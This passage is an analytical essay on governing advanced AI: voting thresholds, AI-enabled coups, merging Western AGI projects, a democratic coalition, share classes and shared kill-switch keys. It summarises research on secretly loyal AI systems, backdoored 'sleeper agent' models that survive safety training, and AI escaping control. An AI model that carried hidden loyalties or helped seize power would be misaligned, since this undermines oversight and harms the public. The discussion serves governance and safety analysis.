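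Members can avoid part of this trade-off by sharing one system that carries out a dangerous action only if enough of them approve. Suppose each of five members has a 5 per cent chance of approving a catastrophic action and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an urgent, legitimate one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a catastrophic action goes ahead | Chance that members block a legitimate action |
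|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | below 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 23% |

A simple majority does well on both counts only if the members decide independently and none has a private copy of the model. If a single event, such as the spread of an ideology, has a 1 per cent chance of turning all five members harmful, no voting rule can bring the risk below 1 per cent.

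### How insiders could seize power

So far, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed many people to obey them. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers held back, enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money, but eventually too few people could be left in key positions for their refusal to matter.

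The head of an AI project could instead build systems that are secretly loyal to him or her. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army deploys them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and this behaviour survived standard safety training. Supporting a coup would take much more judgement than reacting to a date, but the experiment suggests that developers can't rely on standard safety training to remove a hidden instruction.

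Insiders might also keep the best AI to themselves. A few senior people at a company or in a government could use its superhuman help with hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy to gain power before anyone else had similar help. People with the malevolent traits that Althaus and Baumann describe would be most likely to try, but someone who joined with good intentions could also be tempted later, so screening at entry is not enough.

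Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a single hidden loyalty can't affect all of those systems.

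Sharing the strongest systems conflicts with exclusivity if it means handing out copies of the weights. A developer could instead keep the weights on its own servers and let a parliament and the courts use the model there. But insiders who controlled those servers could cut off their access during a coup. Independent copies would be a stronger check on insiders, but would give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

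### One Western project or several

The same tension appears in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers what would change if the United States and its allies merged their AGI projects into one.

The race between Western companies tempts them to neglect safety, and a merger would end it. But regulation could also slow that race. Competition also has some benefits, since rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. If the West pooled its chips, it might gain a longer lead and more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model weights, or even blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause later.

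A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate than several smaller projects combined. Forethought expects a merger to do more to prevent theft by less capable actors than theft by China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal from a merged project. This is a reason to favour merging for anyone worried mainly about terrorists.

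The argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. Without competitors, fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing or detect a secret loyalty. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and it would probably work more closely with the government, which already had a say in who could use the strongest American models in 2026. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if AI progress accelerated enough.

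Designers could put some checks on a single project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models or forbidding it to lobby politicians. But whoever made these rules could repeal them, whereas competing projects are hard to abolish quietly. Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging projects into one would probably do more harm than good, and that the quality of either arrangement's design matters more than the number of projects.

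This verdict depends on how one ranks the dangers. The note assumes that governments can secure several projects well enough to prevent theft, and puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it acknowledges is lower than many estimates. Someone who thinks one theft could end civilisation, or that companies can't be made to race less, could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project.

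One of the note's proposals for restraining a leading project would also weaken exclusivity. The leader would have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (a measure that combines chips and better algorithms) used for its best model. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, competitors would be buying weights about a year behind the frontier. That would limit the leader's dominance, but each buyer would be another possible source of a leak. The note also includes a less risky compromise that keeps several projects but requires a central body to approve any attempt to train a much more capable model.

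### A coalition of democracies

Some proposals would choose the group's members by their form of government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a coalition of democracies. He expects AI soon to resemble "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which could, for example, assign ten million geniuses to military strategy and another ten million to building drones. A country three years behind might be like a medieval army facing Second World War marines. Since AI could also make repression permanent, he thinks it is urgent that the most powerful countries be democracies, or at least have strong protections against such repression.

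In Amodei's plan, coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, track terrorists who try to use AI, share AI's economic benefits among themselves and defend each other. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, and every member would remain sovereign. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join because membership would be so much better than staying outside.

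Amodei worries that no company or government, including a democratic one, can safely be given full control of AI. He wants members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards. For instance, courts and legislatures would oversee autonomous weapons, and governments could not use them against their own people. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. These measures address internal coups more directly than the restrictions on chips do. But the essay does not say how to expel a member that abandons them, or who outside the group would judge whether the founders meet their own standards.

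Jordan Ryan (2026), writing for the Toda Peace Institute in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a pathogen designed with AI or an AI system that escaped human control would threaten people both inside and outside the coalition. Ryan argues that the coalition would struggle to verify what happens outside it, where many of the risks are, and to persuade other countries to follow rules they had no part in writing. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although those with weak hospitals and poor cyber defences are among the most exposed.

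The objection about verification is strong because a coalition without China, such as Belfield's club of chip suppliers, would have little access to the developers of the best open-weight models. The objection about legitimacy is also partly practical, since countries that resent the rules are more likely to help others evade them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's proposal as an alliance closed to autocracies. Since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, people with less at stake should also check his argument.

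Ryan would start a United Nations process on verification before the next big advance in AI and give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards. He would also have a body broader than any coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. He acknowledges that verification is difficult, noting that the United States rejected inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 after a decade of negotiations. He takes this as a reason to begin early, though it could equally be a reason to begin with fewer countries.

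A universal body would also give a voice to governments that might themselves misuse AI. Every country could help write the safety rules and inspect for breaches, while far fewer countries held the model weights and chips. Countries without them would then have some say over the risks they bear without gaining the means to cause a catastrophe, though they would still have to trust the countries with weights and chips to follow the rules.

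### Spreading ownership more widely than control

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes giving outsiders a financial stake. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals. Bostrom says that he is not very confident in the model, and that current arrangements already partly resemble it.

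He argues that investors would have less reason to race against or sabotage a company they partly own, and that property law is better tested than any institution invented for AGI. Private ownership would also be fairer than nationalisation by the United States, which would shut out about 96 per cent of the world's people. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, and the poorest people would own almost nothing under either.

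Whether the model would keep out a wealthy bad actor depends on the voting rules. A small investor gets a share of the profits but no access to the weights, and so remains outside the regime. A controlling investor can replace the directors, who can replace everyone else. An investor can gain control quickly. Elon Musk disclosed a stake of about 9 per cent in Twitter in April 2022 and owned the whole company by the end of October.

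Bostrom suggests several classes of shares to separate profits from control. In his illustration, Class A shares carry one vote, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, but the other classes might be limited to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders. If 90 per cent of the shares were Class A, 9 per cent Class B and 1 per cent Class C, a billionaire who bought every Class A share would own most of the company but have only 90 of every 1,180 votes, or under 8 per cent.

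That would keep the billionaire from taking control, but the holders of 1 per cent of the shares would have about 85 per cent of the votes. If one of them turned harmful, ordinary shareholders could do almost nothing. Class C shares would also need strict rules on sale and inheritance. Citizenship of an approved country would be poor evidence of good intentions. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports the objection that the model doesn't deal with misuse, and Bostrom's reply that it could be extended to do so. Most of the safeguards for keeping harmful actors out would have to come from that extension.

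Anthropic has faced a version of this choice. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company was preparing shares with extra votes for Amodei and its other founders, to protect them from shareholder pressure. Such shares could help the founders resist investors who want to cut safety spending. They could also make the founders harder to restrain, which would make the independent trust that controls who sits on the company's board more important.

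### Guarding against outsiders and insiders together

Dividing control does the most against both dangers, provided that nobody can act alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest shared keys for an international monopoly. In the version Bostrom describes, data centres run only while enough countries keep sending signed electronic messages. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed six messages, any four countries could shut the machines down, but no three could. He proposes this mainly to deter a government from seizing an AI company, but it could also stop a company or government that was misusing the system. The host country might remove the mechanism, so engineers would have to build it into the chips in a way that is very hard to undo.

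Limits on individuals apply the same principle inside an organisation. A laboratory could require two people to approve any copying or retraining of its best model, and keep records that neither can alter. This would stop one disloyal engineer, but not a chief executive who can dismiss both approvers. Nuclear launch controls in the United States have the same gap, because more than one officer is needed to carry out a launch but the president alone can order it.

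Outside auditors could help protect against a company's own leaders, if the auditors have enough access and don't depend on the company. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only use the model, failed. Finding a secret loyalty may therefore require giving more people access to the weights. Auditors could inspect the weights on the developer's premises, which would limit the risk of theft.

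It is harder to keep testers independent of the AI companies. Amodei wants qualified third parties to test frontier models and the government to have the power to block unsafe ones, and he cites the FAA as an example. The FAA delegated much of its certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. If AI companies employ most of the people able to test a frontier model, governments will be tempted to delegate in the same way.

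Expulsion works only if the expelled member depends on the others. A group can cut off a member's access to a shared model or stop selling it chips, but can't take back weights that the member has copied. Voting rules can also block expulsion. The United Nations can expel a state only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto its own expulsion. A better rule would exclude the accused member from the vote, require a large majority of the rest, and allow immediate suspension while the others investigate.

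Even a successful expulsion may remove a restraint on the expelled state. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and six months later Russia was no longer bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. An AI group that expelled a state might lose the right to inspect that state's data centres. It would be safer to suspend the state's access to chips and models but continue inspections, if the state agreed to them.

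### How long such checks have lasted

Checks on transformative AI have no track record yet, so the evidence comes from governments and companies. Casper names the Republic of Venice as the longest-lasting continuous government, at about 1,100 years. Venice was a closed group. It began restricting its Great Council to certain families in 1297, and its leader, the doge, shared power with several councils. When Doge Marino Faliero plotted to make himself a prince in 1355, the Council of Ten had him beheaded. So a closed regime can restrain its own leader for centuries, though most Venetians had no vote.

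Venice is an exception. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a national constitution typically lasts about 19 years. Many end in peaceful reform rather than tyranny. But a group that had to control transformative AI indefinitely would need its rules to last far longer than usual, or to change without letting a harmful member take control.

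The best-known test of a board's power at an AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him, including Toner, lost their seats. Whether or not the board had good reasons, its legal power was not enough to keep him out without the support of staff and investors. A company whose AI did most of the work would depend less on its staff, which could make a good board more effective but could also make a bad chief executive harder to stop.

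Pressure on such checks can also be gradual. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public's interest alongside its shareholders'. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this could lead some investors to value its shares less. If they do, the company's public commitments will cost it money each time it raises funds, and its competitors may not have that cost.

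More encouragingly, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk. The two had been disputing the company's limits on military use of its models. A court could therefore protect an AI developer from a much more powerful part of the government. But judges rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and in the coup that Davidson and colleagues fear most, AI systems loyal to the leader would have replaced those officials.
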